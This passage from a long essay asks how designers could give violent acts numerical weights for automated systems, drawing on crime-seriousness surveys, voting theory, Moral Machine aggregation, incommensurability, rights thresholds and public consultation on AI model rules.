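- Ana: threat, locking in, slap
- Ben: locking in, slap, threat
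- Carla: slap, threat, locking in

Two of the three think the threat is worse than locking someone in, two think locking someone in is worse than the slap, and two think the slap is worse than the threat. The majority's ranking is circular, so a program cannot use it to identify the least bad act.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions:

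- If everyone thinks one act is worse than another, the group ranking puts them in that order.
- The group's order of two acts depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

The theorem does not make every combined judgement arbitrary. A majority vote works when there are only two acts to choose between, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but people who largely agree on the order of grave crimes will seldom produce a circle. It also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so it doesn't apply to the mean of the ten scores, provided that a point on one person's scale means the same as a point on another's.

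The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't solve Arrow's problem unless there is some way to compare people's scales. But he also showed that a rough comparison can be enough.

In the slap example, six people put the slap 8 points below the bicycle theft, and four put it 40 points above. Suppose each point from the four is worth *k* points from the six. In total, the slap is then worse than the theft if 4 × 40 × *k* is more than 6 × 8, which means *k* must be above 0.3. Everyone's scale fixes the theft at 10, so *k* can be below 0.3 only if the four take bicycle theft less than a third as seriously as the six do. A designer who thinks this unlikely can conclude that the slap is worse by this method without knowing *k* exactly.

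The geometric mean doesn't need this comparison to put the two acts in order. If one person's numbers are all three times too high, the scores for the slap and the theft rise by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But it requires true ratios as answers, and it gives a drop from 2 to 1 the same influence as a drop from 50 to 25. Sen's work does not settle whether this is fair to the people who said 50.

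### Letting a machine vote

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed to automate the whole process, using the example of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of possible outcomes and choose the one they prefer.
2. A program learns from each person's choices how much that person cares about features such as the number of victims, their age and their species.
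3. The program averages these individual weights to make one model of society.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, the program uses the model to predict how people would vote on the available outcomes, and picks the winner.

The last step would apply only if the car had no way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it. Noothigattu and colleagues built the system from 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 per visitor, which is fewer than the few dozen they suggest collecting. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) also mentions kidney exchanges and help with judicial deliberation as possible uses.

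Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system, although well-known rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Their model of society is a version of Thurstone's, in which the appeal of each outcome follows a bell curve, and all the curves have the same width. In this model, the outcome with the highest average appeal wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support.

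The proof avoids Arrow's problem because its model limits the kinds of votes that the rule can receive, but real people may not fit that model. Suppose that 60% of people strongly want to spare passengers and 40% want just as strongly to spare pedestrians. The averaged model will favor passengers, but only one-fifth as strongly as the 60% do. It would look the same if everyone had that mild preference. The voting rules agree partly because the program has already averaged out the disagreement between the two groups.

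Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how this averaging affects a minority. They considered two groups, each with members who all think alike, and looked only at the cases on which the groups disagree. In their model, a minority of 40% does not get its way in 40% of these disputes, as the table shows.

| Share of all cases on which the groups agree | Disputes that a 40% minority wins |
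|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 37% |
| 1 in 6 | 26% |
| 1 in 18 | 11% |

The minority gets less than its share, and the shortfall is greatest when the groups disagree most. The minority does even worse if people exaggerate their answers to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues proved that if the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Casual visitors to a website are unlikely to plan their answers like this, but a lobby might if it knew the answers would control real cars.

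"Tyranny of the majority" describes the result when people exaggerate their answers better than the result when they answer honestly. Averaging honest answers leaves the minority better off than ordinary majority voting, because the minority would lose every dispute if people voted separately on each case. Taking the median of each weight is no improvement, because with two such groups the majority again wins everything. A program could instead adopt the preferences of one person drawn at random. Each group would then get its proper share on average and nobody would gain by lying, but Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that critics think this leaves too much to chance.

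Other rules give groups that keep losing more influence over later decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports a test of such rules on Moral Machine data, with models of countries as the voters and 100 rounds of 100 options each. It adds that the results do not show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning. A drawback of these rules is that two identical accidents could have different victims because a different country was due to win.

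Proportional influence is also a doubtful aim for judgements about violence. If 40% of people think it is acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, it doesn't follow that a program should overlook such beatings in 40% of disputed cases.

### Keeping the disagreement

A designer can store all the ratings, as PluriHarms does, instead of reducing them to one number. The entry for the slap would then show that 60% of raters said 2 and 40% said 50. A program could act alone when raters mostly agreed and refer the case to a person when they did not. Someone would have to decide how much disagreement should trigger a referral, and referral would be too slow in some cases, such as when a car's brakes have failed.

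The person who receives the case may also be swayed by the split. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, learning how others had divided made some people more confident and others less confident. Confidence rose in 25.9% of the judgements where it had room to rise, compared with 8.6% in the control group. When people also saw how certain each side was, those in the minority held their position better if their own side was at least as certain as the majority. Chen and colleagues note that this could help minorities resist pressure but could also keep mistakes from being corrected. Anyone deciding a referred case should probably record an opinion before looking at the ratings.

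In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning. A developer specifies who should sit on an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men, and a model predicts how each juror would rate the act. The developer then has to state openly whose views count, and other people can object. But a developer could try one jury after another until one gave a convenient answer. Balancing the jury by background may achieve little, since the PluriHarms raters' traits explained little of their disagreement. Choosing jurors by their past ratings would capture more of the disagreement, but the developer would then come close to choosing the verdict.

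Separate weights for each community would let a program follow local opinion. Some statistical support for this comes from earlier work, cited in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, in which grouping people by country made predictions of Moral Machine choices more accurate. But most of the disagreement in the Baltimore ratings was between people of the same group, and local weights would hide it just as a global average does. They would also need frequent revision, because attitudes to violence can change quickly.

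Local weights would mainly harm people who reject the local view. A program that used Guinean weights would treat some beatings as less serious even when the victim was a Guinean woman who rejects wife-beating. If a couple moved from Guinea to the Dominican Republic, the same slap would count as more serious. A designer could reduce the harm by letting communities judge only the attacker and giving the victim's injury the same weight everywhere, but some communities might reject that division too.

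## Whether violence can be weighed on a single scale

Better raters and a fairer way of combining their answers would not help if the mistake lies in using a number at all. Someone who thinks so can accept that people understand how bad a slap is, and still deny that 2, 50 or any other figure expresses it. The argument goes like this:

1. Two things can go on one scale only if some unit measures both.
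2. No unit measures harm, wrongness and the violation of a right.
3. A violent act usually involves all three.
4. So a single weight for a violent act misdescribes at least one of them.

Values are *incommensurable* if no common unit can measure them. When a husband slaps his wife, days of soreness measure part of the harm, but they don't measure his contempt for her or account for her right not to be hit. A designer could add days of soreness to degrees of contempt, but the total would depend on how many days the designer decided each degree of contempt was worth.

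Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't rule out comparing violent acts. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, points out that two things can be compared without a unit. No unit measures both justice and mercy, yet a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over a parking ticket. Anyone can likewise say that a massacre is worse than a shove. But a program needs a unit to add up three bruises and compare the total with a broken arm.

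### How people combine harm and wrongness

Most people asked to rate how serious a crime is readily give a single number. To find out what goes into that number, criminologists have had the same people rate harm and wrongness separately. Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, used 336 questionnaires from residents of Dallas. Their seriousness ratings followed either the harm or the wrongness of a crime, whichever they thought greater. A substantial minority saw no differences in moral gravity between crimes and judged seriousness by harm alone.

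In Flanders, Adriaenssen, Paoli and colleagues found in 2018 that the balance between harm and wrongness changed from offence to offence, but harm was not the better predictor of seriousness for any of them. Akdeniz (2020), in *What Makes a Crime Serious?*, describes that survey and reports a different result from Istanbul, where 310 students at a private university rated Warr's list of offences from 0 to 10. Across the offences, their average ratings fitted the formula

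seriousness = 0.53 × wrongness + 0.52 × harm − 0.95.

The formula accounted for 97% of the variation between offences. It gives a point of wrongness about the same weight as a point of harm, which looks like the exchange rate that the argument rules out.

However, the rate changes with the kind of crime. For offences that involved death, injury or the risk of it, the formula was

seriousness = 0.52 × wrongness + 1.07 × harm − 5.98,

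so a point of harm counted for about two points of wrongness. The fit was also much looser for individuals. Their ratings of an offence's harm and wrongness explained between 16% and 56% of the differences in how serious they thought it was. When a speeding driver killed a pedestrian, those differences followed wrongness almost entirely, presumably because everyone agreed about the harm. When a man ran his hands over a woman on a bus, they mainly followed harm. The students gave all three sets of ratings in one sitting, so some may have kept their answers in line with one another, which would make the formula fit better than it should.

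Some evidence suggests that people in one place combine harm and wrongness in similar ways. *Assessing Crime Seriousness*, a survey of 1,099 residents of Flanders, found that people used the two similarly whatever their personal values. But Visschers and Paoli found that Flemish police officers and residents weighted them differently. The Istanbul students also relied on harm more than people in the other countries had.

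Two quantities can be combined in a regular way without sharing a unit. One can predict the price of a flat from its floor area and its walking time from a station, for example, because both affect what buyers will pay. Harm and wrongness can likewise both affect how serious people think a crime is. These surveys therefore do not refute the argument's second premise, but they weaken its conclusion. A number can describe seriousness fairly well, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of harm or of wrongness.

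### Twenty deaths by bomb and by poison

The American survey of 1977 gives a more direct comparison, because its items included bombs in public buildings and a factory that knowingly polluted a city's water. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published these scores:

| Stated result | Bomb | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| No victims mentioned, or nobody injured | 24.5 | 13.0 |
| One person hurt or ill, no treatment needed | 33.0 | 6.9 |
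| Twenty people hurt or ill, no treatment needed | 30.5 | 19.7 |
| One person dies | 43.9 | 19.9 |
| Twenty people die | 72.1 | 39.1 |

Twenty people die in both items in the last row, but the bomb scored almost twice as much as the poison, so the scores can't be measuring deaths alone. A designer can't convert one column into the other by adding a fixed number of points for bombing, because the gap is 11.5 points when nobody is hurt and 33 when twenty people die. Multiplying by a fixed number doesn't work either, because the ratio varies from about 1.5 to 4.8. Some of this variation is noise. The factory scored less when it made one person ill than when the item mentioned no victims, perhaps because raters who read about a poisoned city imagined many. But noise is unlikely to explain why the bomb scored higher in every row.

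Guerrero (2022), in *Law and Violence*, argues that violence as such deserves no extra weight, and that punishment should depend on how much wrongful harm an offender caused or risked and on how culpable the offender was. American law instead treats violent crimes as a separate class, with longer sentences and less chance of parole. Yet of almost 6.5 million violent crimes in the United States in 2018, about 4 million were simple assaults, which cause slight injuries or none. Nonviolent crimes can be far worse. Guerrero would rather have an arm broken than lose a lifetime's savings to fraud. In Flint, Michigan, officials' misuse of public money led to contaminated drinking water, lead poisoning among children and at least twelve deaths, and prosecutors brought charges that the law classes as nonviolent.

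If Guerrero is right, the raters in 1977 either made a mistake or noticed a real difference in harm or culpability. Guerrero counts public fear as harm, and a bomb may well cause more of it than polluted water. The bomber may also have wanted people to die, while the factory's managers only accepted the danger. The survey results can't be used to tell which explanation is correct. Guerrero suspects that people overrate violence because they picture the horrifying cases shown on television, and because its harm is easy to see. The second reason is a weak explanation here, since both descriptions stated that twenty people died.

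Guerrero's notion of wrongful harm also avoids the problem of the missing unit. Only harms that violate a right count towards the total, so nobody has to convert a violated right into an amount of pain. Someone who loses a job to a fair competitor is harmed, for example, but has no right against that harm, so it doesn't count. This works for most assaults, but less well for wrongs that do almost no harm. If a nurse slaps an unconscious patient who never finds out and has no mark, the harm is close to zero, but many people would still think the act serious. Guerrero also leaves culpability as a separate factor, so a designer would need a way to combine it with harm.

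### Injuries that no number fits

Even two harms can be hard to put on one scale. Suppose a punch leaves one man deaf in one ear, and a year of threats makes another afraid to leave his house. Many people would say that neither has suffered the worse harm. A program that stores one number for each harm can record that judgement only by giving both harms the same number.

Now suppose that the bruise from the punch had healed a day sooner. The punch would be slightly less bad, so its number would have to fall, perhaps from 40 to 39.9, and the program would treat it as less bad than the threats. But people who could not say which man was worse off would hardly change their minds over one day of bruising. No set of numbers can match all of these judgements, because a number that is neither higher nor lower than 40 has to be 40.

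Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made it using the example of careers in law and music. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal one doesn't make it seem better than the musical one. Raz concluded that neither option is better, that they aren't equally good, and that they can't be compared.

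Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of a relationship. People feel indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz held that a person who sees companionship as exchangeable for money is not capable of it. A parent who named a price for letting a stranger hit their child would cause similar alarm. Chang objected that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Since a program is not a parent or spouse, Raz's point applies more to the people who would ask it for such a price.

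Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, drew a different conclusion from the small-improvement argument. Two things can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. To show that the punch and the threats are comparable, one can imagine a series of progressively milder ear injuries, ending with an afternoon of ringing. The threats are clearly worse than the ringing. Each step in the series is tiny, and Chang thinks that a tiny difference of one kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, the threats must be comparable with every injury in the series, including the deafness. This argument may prove too much, because it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald.

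Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Worse" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be neither true nor false that the deafness is worse than the fear. Others think there is a correct ranking, but we don't know enough to find it.

A single figure is too precise, however this dispute is settled. The program could store a range for each harm, such as 30 to 50 for the punch and 35 to 55 for the threats, and rank one above the other only if every reasonable choice of weights did so. If the bruising lasted a day less, the range for the punch would fall slightly but still overlap with the range for the threats. A killing, with a range of 400 to 900, would still rank as worse than either.

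Ranges create a problem if a program may choose freely between harms on a par. It could accept the threats in place of the punch, and later accept a slightly worse punch in place of the threats. Each exchange looks permissible, but together they leave someone with a worse injury than the original punch. Broome's answer to the same puzzle about careers is that a person who chooses law over music has also turned down any worse career in music. A program could follow this advice by recording the options it has rejected.

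### Wrongs that nothing smaller can outweigh

Some people can easily compare a killing with a bruise but think no number of bruises could equal a killing. The designer of the conscience formula would rather pinch any number of people lightly than kill one, and sorted wrongs into two main levels to reflect this. The upper level includes intentional killing, torture and child abuse, and the lower level includes lying, stealing and causing minor injuries through negligence. The upper level has *lexical priority*, so no amount of lower-level wrong can outweigh one upper-level wrong. The program therefore needs exchange rates only between wrongs on the same level.

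The standard difficulty is risk. Suppose a program must either bruise a million people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. If it treats a chance of a killing as a fraction of a killing, the risky option contains a billionth of an upper-level wrong and the other option contains none, so the program bruises the million people. Almost anything a program does, even sending a van down one street instead of another, changes somebody's chance of dying by some such amount. The upper level would therefore settle nearly every decision.

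The designer tries to avoid this by putting minor risks to life on the lower level and major ones on the upper. But small risks add up. If an act exposes each of 1,000 people to a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A program would count this as a thousand minor wrongs if it classified each risk separately, but as one grave wrong if it combined them first. The designer would have to choose between these methods and would still need a numerical threshold between minor and major risks.

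The border between minor and major pain is just as hard to draw, and the designer proposes to blur it with probabilities. An hour of pain has a 1% chance of belonging on the upper level if its intensity is 4, a 55% chance if it is 5, and a 99% chance if it is 6. The program divides the weight of the pain between the two levels in those proportions. But nothing on the lower level can outweigh even 1% of a weight on the upper one, so an hour of pain at intensity 4 would count for more than any number of lies and thefts. The blurring moves the border down to the mildest pain with any chance of being major.

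The philosopher James Griffin described a weaker kind of priority, in which *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another. On this view, a killing that is certain to happen might outrank any number of bruises, while a one-in-a-billion chance of a killing would not. This avoids the worst results of a stricter priority, but someone has to decide how much is enough.

### Rights and thresholds

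Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as entries in a total. A constraint against murder forbids committing one no matter how many others it would prevent, which a large weight does not do. A program that gives each murder a weight of 100 and tries to keep the total low, for example, will commit one murder to prevent two others.

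Constraints let a designer keep numbers for harm and use rules for rights, so the lack of a common unit no longer matters. But in extreme cases, a program with an absolute constraint would let a whole city die rather than kill one innocent person. Many philosophers who believe in constraints therefore accept a threshold, above which the constraint no longer applies. The program might be barred from killing one person to save 1,000 or fewer, but not to save more.

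Adding a threshold to the constraint brings back the need for a number. For a single killing, a threshold of 1,000 gives the same answers as a weight of 1,000, and the conscience formula's figure of 1,000,000 for someone completely out of danger would work equally well as a threshold. The two approaches can still differ when there is more than one victim. Suppose that saving 1,500 people requires two killings. If each killing has a weight of 1,000, the total of 2,000 exceeds 1,500 and the program refuses. If the constraint instead lapses once more than 1,000 lives are at stake, the program compares two deaths with 1,500 and kills both people.

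It is hard to see why killing should be permissible to save 1,001 people but not to save 1,000. Defenders of thresholds can reply that many real differences have no sharp border, such as the difference between being bald and not being bald. That is a fair defence of the moral view, but it doesn't help a programmer, who has to tell the program what to do at 1,000.

### The case for a rough number

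People who reject numbers for violence still have to trade it against other goods. Governments allow traffic to move at speeds they know will kill some people, because slower journeys have drawbacks too. Guerrero points out that courts already put figures on injuries when they award compensation, and that doctors do so when they allocate scarce treatment. These practices show that people can make such decisions, but they are weaker evidence of a common unit. A court that awards money for a broken jaw is trying to make up for the injury after the event, and the award doesn't give anyone the right to break a jaw for that sum.

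A related reply is that refusing to write down a number leaves an implicit one in place. The Bureau of Justice Statistics made this point about institutions in general, which express a view of a crime's severity whenever they punish it with a life sentence or a few years in prison. Similarly, if a program bruises eight people rather than break one person's arm, but breaks the arm rather than bruise twelve, it acts as if a broken arm equals somewhere between eight and twelve bruises. Writing the figure down at least lets other people object to it.

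Still, a program can refuse to weigh injuries on a single scale without implying an exchange rate between them. A program that would bruise any number of people to save one arm has no finite exchange rate, and neither does one that passes every such case to a person. The reply applies to programs that trade one injury against another consistently. Those are the programs somebody would want weights for, so the reply is a good reason to publish the rates they use.

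The most practical defence of a single scale is that it can be useful without being exact. Guerrero suggests sorting crimes into five categories of wrongful harm, as meteorologists sort hurricanes. A court could use such categories to compare a fraud with an assault, but not to tell whether two crimes in category three outweigh one in category four. A range of values would settle more cases. Suppose reasonable people judge a broken arm to be as bad as anywhere from 4 to 10 bruises. A program that must either break one person's arm or bruise three people should then bruise the three, whichever figure is right. If it would have to bruise twelve people, it should break the arm. The range leaves the choice open only when the number of people to be bruised is between 4 and 10, and in those cases the program could ask a person or draw lots.

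Using a range addresses much of the objection to exact weights, but a range can also be wrong. A range that covers only harm still omits the violated right, so the designer needs a constraint or a separate entry for that right.

### A rule about what may be counted

A scheme can also exclude certain facts from the calculation. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving that put human life ahead of animals and property, a form of lexical priority. In unavoidable accidents, the commission prohibited any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of people injured might be justifiable.

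A car that followed these rules could not act on the preference for saving the young that many Moral Machine visitors expressed. It also could not value lives partly by looks, as the designer of the ethics calculator planned to do. More survey data would not change this, because the prohibition does not depend on how many people share the preference. Some people would object that a child who dies loses more years than an old man does, so ignoring age leaves out part of the harm. The commission's rule in effect puts people's equal standing ahead of that difference.

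A ban on setting victims off against one another may be compatible with allowing cars to reduce the number of injuries, if the policy is judged before any accident happens. When people don't know whether they will be in the smaller or the larger group, a policy of injuring fewer people lowers the risk for each of them. This reasoning doesn't justify choosing between particular people at the scene. It is also weaker for those who can expect to be in the smaller group, such as cyclists who usually ride alone.

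The rule also leaves open how to compare injuries of different severity. A car that minimised only the number of people injured would kill one person rather than bruise two. The commission can hardly have wanted that, so a programmer who follows the rule and ignores victims' age and sex still has to decide how many bruises equal a broken arm.

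## Who may fix the weights, and for how long

A programmer deciding how many bruises equal a broken arm can survey the public, but the results show only what people approve of. A survey of British husbands in 1850 might well have found that most supported a husband's right to discipline his wife. Even if accurate, that finding would have been no reason to think the beatings were right. David Hume argued in 1740 that facts about what people do or feel don't establish what they ought to do without a moral premise. Anyone who turns ratings into weights therefore needs a premise about whose approval counts, and why.

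### Four answers, tested on one town

Suppose 80% of adults in a town think a husband may beat his wife for going out without telling him. As in the divided society described earlier, the average rating for such a beating is 2 out of 10. On average, residents rate the theft of a motorbike 5 and the same beating by a stranger 8. The police have one free car and two calls, one from a woman whose husband is beating her for going out and one about a man stealing a motorbike. Software that ranks calls by the town's averages sends the car to the motorbike theft.

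A relativist, who holds that each society's weights bind only that society, would accept this. The best argument for relativism is that nobody can judge other people's morals from a neutral position, and that outsiders who believed they were neutral have often done great damage. The American Anthropological Association raised this worry in 1947, when it asked how the planned declaration of human rights could be more than a statement of Western values. The worry also applies with some force to a handful of software companies in California.

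But it is unclear which society the woman belongs to. She lives in the town, but also in a country whose law may forbid the beating, and she may belong to a congregation that condemns it. Relativism also implies that reformers are wrong until their society comes to agree with them. If approval in a country stands at 57% and falls by 1.3 points a year, the average rate in the household surveys, it drops below half in the sixth year. On a majority version of relativism, the beating then becomes wrong, though nothing about the beating has changed. Bernard Williams added in 1972 that "values differ, so nobody should interfere" relies on a rule meant for every society, and relativists deny that such rules exist.

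Universalists set a floor that no local majority can lower, usually human rights. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 without a vote against it, though eight states abstained and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Its 1993 declaration on violence against women tells states not to invoke custom, tradition or religion as an excuse. In the town, the floor need not import a foreign number. The rule could be that a beating by a husband never counts for less than the same beating by a stranger, which the townspeople themselves rate at 8. The car then goes to the woman. (A town determined to avoid this could lower its figure for strangers, so the rule works only where people care about strangers' assaults.)

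The objection that worries me least in practice, and philosophers most, is that rights need a foundation everyone can accept.

A more practical difficulty for a designer is that rights treaties contain no weights and leave open what falls below their minimum standard. Courts have to decide, as they did in the case of Anthony Tyrer, who was birched on the Isle of Man. The island's Attorney General argued that the punishment could not be degrading, since it did not outrage local opinion. The European Court of Human Rights replied that the islanders might favour the birch precisely because it degraded people. It also called the European Convention a "living instrument" that judges must read in the light of present-day conditions, which means that judges can change the minimum standard over time.

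A third position, idealisation, replaces what people think with what they would think if they were informed and impartial. In the philosopher Roderick Firth's well-known 1952 version, an act is right if an observer who knew all the facts and had no stake in them would approve of it. Idealisation is attractive because it keeps people's own values and removes only their mistakes. There is some evidence that information matters, since very few women in the Bangladeshi experiment justified a beating once they knew the wife had meant no wrong.

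Everyone in the town already knows the facts, though, including that the wife went out on purpose, and 80% still side with her husband. Impartiality would have to change their minds, but a person who thinks wives owe obedience may believe that this view is already impartial. Nobody can interview the idealised townspeople either, so the designer has to guess their answer, and the guess will probably be close to the designer's own view. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against this in the rules for its models, which state that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. Idealisation is more useful as a way to run a survey, in which people read a full description of the injury and judge it before they know whether they will be the husband or the wife.

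Proceduralists hold that a decision's authority comes from how it was made. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that because people will go on disagreeing about morality, the task is to find principles they can all regard as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Gabriel considered three ways to do this: identifying values that different traditions already share, possibly human rights; asking what principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society; and combining people's views through voting or other methods.

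Suppose the town draws 50 women and 50 men by lot, and after two weekends of discussion they vote 65 to 35 to keep the husband's exemption. A proceduralist can object that the women spoke in front of their husbands, or that no vote may remove one group's equal standing. Both are good objections, but the second is itself a floor, because it limits what a vote can decide. Leaving the men out might not help, because in many of the countries surveyed women accept wife-beating more often than men do. A fair process therefore seems a good way to set weights above a floor, but a poor way to decide whether there should be one.

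### What companies have asked the public

Developers of language models have tried several such processes. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and software groups those who vote similarly. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Anthropic trained a small model on the resulting "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible responses, and compared it with a model trained on the list its employees had written.

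The two lists shared about half of their concepts and values. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. People judged the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the public's model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories tested. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the exercise led to one lasting change, an added principle on disability rights.

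The organisers made many decisions, and Anthropic deserves credit for listing them. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted nonsense. They supplied 21 statements to start people off. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it judged hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, including one that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Staff then merged overlapping statements among the remaining 275 and reworded them for training.

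A statement also needed support from both of the opinion groups that Polis found. That protects a minority from rules it rejects, but it would work badly for a list of violent acts. In the town, neither "a husband may beat his wife" nor "a husband may not beat his wife" would pass, so the list would leave out wife-beating. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the choices of crowdworkers, and treats the public model's good performance as encouraging. The first claim is right, but good performance shows only that public input did not spoil the model, and leaves open whether the right people gave that input.

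For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each request, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political, sexual and graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

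Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and it warns that its ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may have influenced how the model interpreted the rules. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Rules about grave physical harm presumably rank near the top, so they would be among the rules the public influences least.

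In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an assembly with no human members. They drew profiles of citizens from US census data and had language models answer as those citizens would. The small model matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before retraining and 90.6% afterwards, and its political bias fell. This is good evidence that a developer can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but not that anyone authorised the target. A real juror can change sides after hearing a neighbour describe being beaten, whereas a simulated one gives whatever answer a model predicts for a person of that age, sex and occupation. Zhang and colleagues also found that panels of models can agree where people are split.

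None of these exercises asked anyone for a weight. People approved general rules, ranked responses or did not exist.

### Proposals from 2026

Some newer proposals would give the public a standing role. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who serve for two years. After three months of briefings, they would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer would have to train a model on one of the three to win federal contracts. Each constitution would last two years, and a government centre for AI standards could recall the council earlier if the technology changed.

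The time limit is the best part of the plan. The plan's weak point is that council members, briefed with material compiled by experts from government and industry, select from submitted constitutions instead of drafting their own. If no submission sets a firm rule on violence in the home, the council can't add one at the start. Developers could also choose whichever of the three constitutions suited them, or give up the contracts.

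*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that governments building their own models draft, test and revise a constitution in repeated rounds with citizens. It argues that a state has a democratic legitimacy that a company can't claim. That may be true, but the town is also a democracy, and that doesn't help the woman who called the police.

The paper also reports that the constitution stays stable when people of good intent hold 75% of the seats on the deliberating committee, even if half of the citizens are assumed to be malevolent. If a lottery filled 12 seats from that population, the chance of drawing at least nine well-intentioned members would be 299 in 4,096, or about 7%. Someone would therefore have to screen the members and would gain a good deal of power by doing so. Stability is also welcome only if the label "malevolent" is correct, and it would be part of the problem if the half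 who want change were the women of the town.

### Rules without a table

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec relies on these values and on judgement, and has no table of acts and weights.

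This avoids some of the faults of a table. Nobody has to list every kind of punch in advance, and a model can consider a relationship or a provocation that no survey covered. But thezvi notes that the five values often conflict, and a model that settles those conflicts consistently will behave as if it had weights. Researchers could estimate these weights from its choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did for lives, but the public cannot read or dispute them beforehand.

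It is clearer who sets the model's boundaries than whose values decide a particular case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. Below that level, much depends on interpretation. Care includes following relevant social norms, which in the town favour the husband, while minimising harm favours the wife. A sensible model would surely put her injury first, but that ranking has to come from training, the Spec's more detailed rules, or the text the model learned from, because the values alone do not establish it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

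### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

Even if everyone accepted a set of weights for human conduct, those weights might not suit a machine. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a version of the trolley problem set in a mine. Four miners are on a runaway train that will hit a wall. Someone can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether switching was permissible and whether it should happen.

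| Whose conduct people judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that company engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it to switch | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. They judged the robot more strictly when the description mentioned its engineers, although any robot that can switch a train presumably has engineers. A designer who required two-thirds approval would let the repairman switch the train but not the programmed robot.

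The fall in permissibility from the robot to the programmed robot is statistically significant (p = 0.029), while the fall from the robot to the engineers just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.053). Judgements of whether the switch should happen differ clearly between the engineers and the robot (p = 0.001), but the difference between the engineers and the repairman is just short of significance (p = 0.058). The study covers only one dilemma and one country, and Chen and Xie did not say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on examples.

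They offer two explanations. People may accept a desperate choice by a man at a lever but object to making it a standing policy for every future case. Or they may object to leaving a decision about life and death to a machine at all. A designer would respond to the first objection by rewriting the policy and to the second by keeping a person at the lever. In written comments, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, so delegation explains at least some of the unease.

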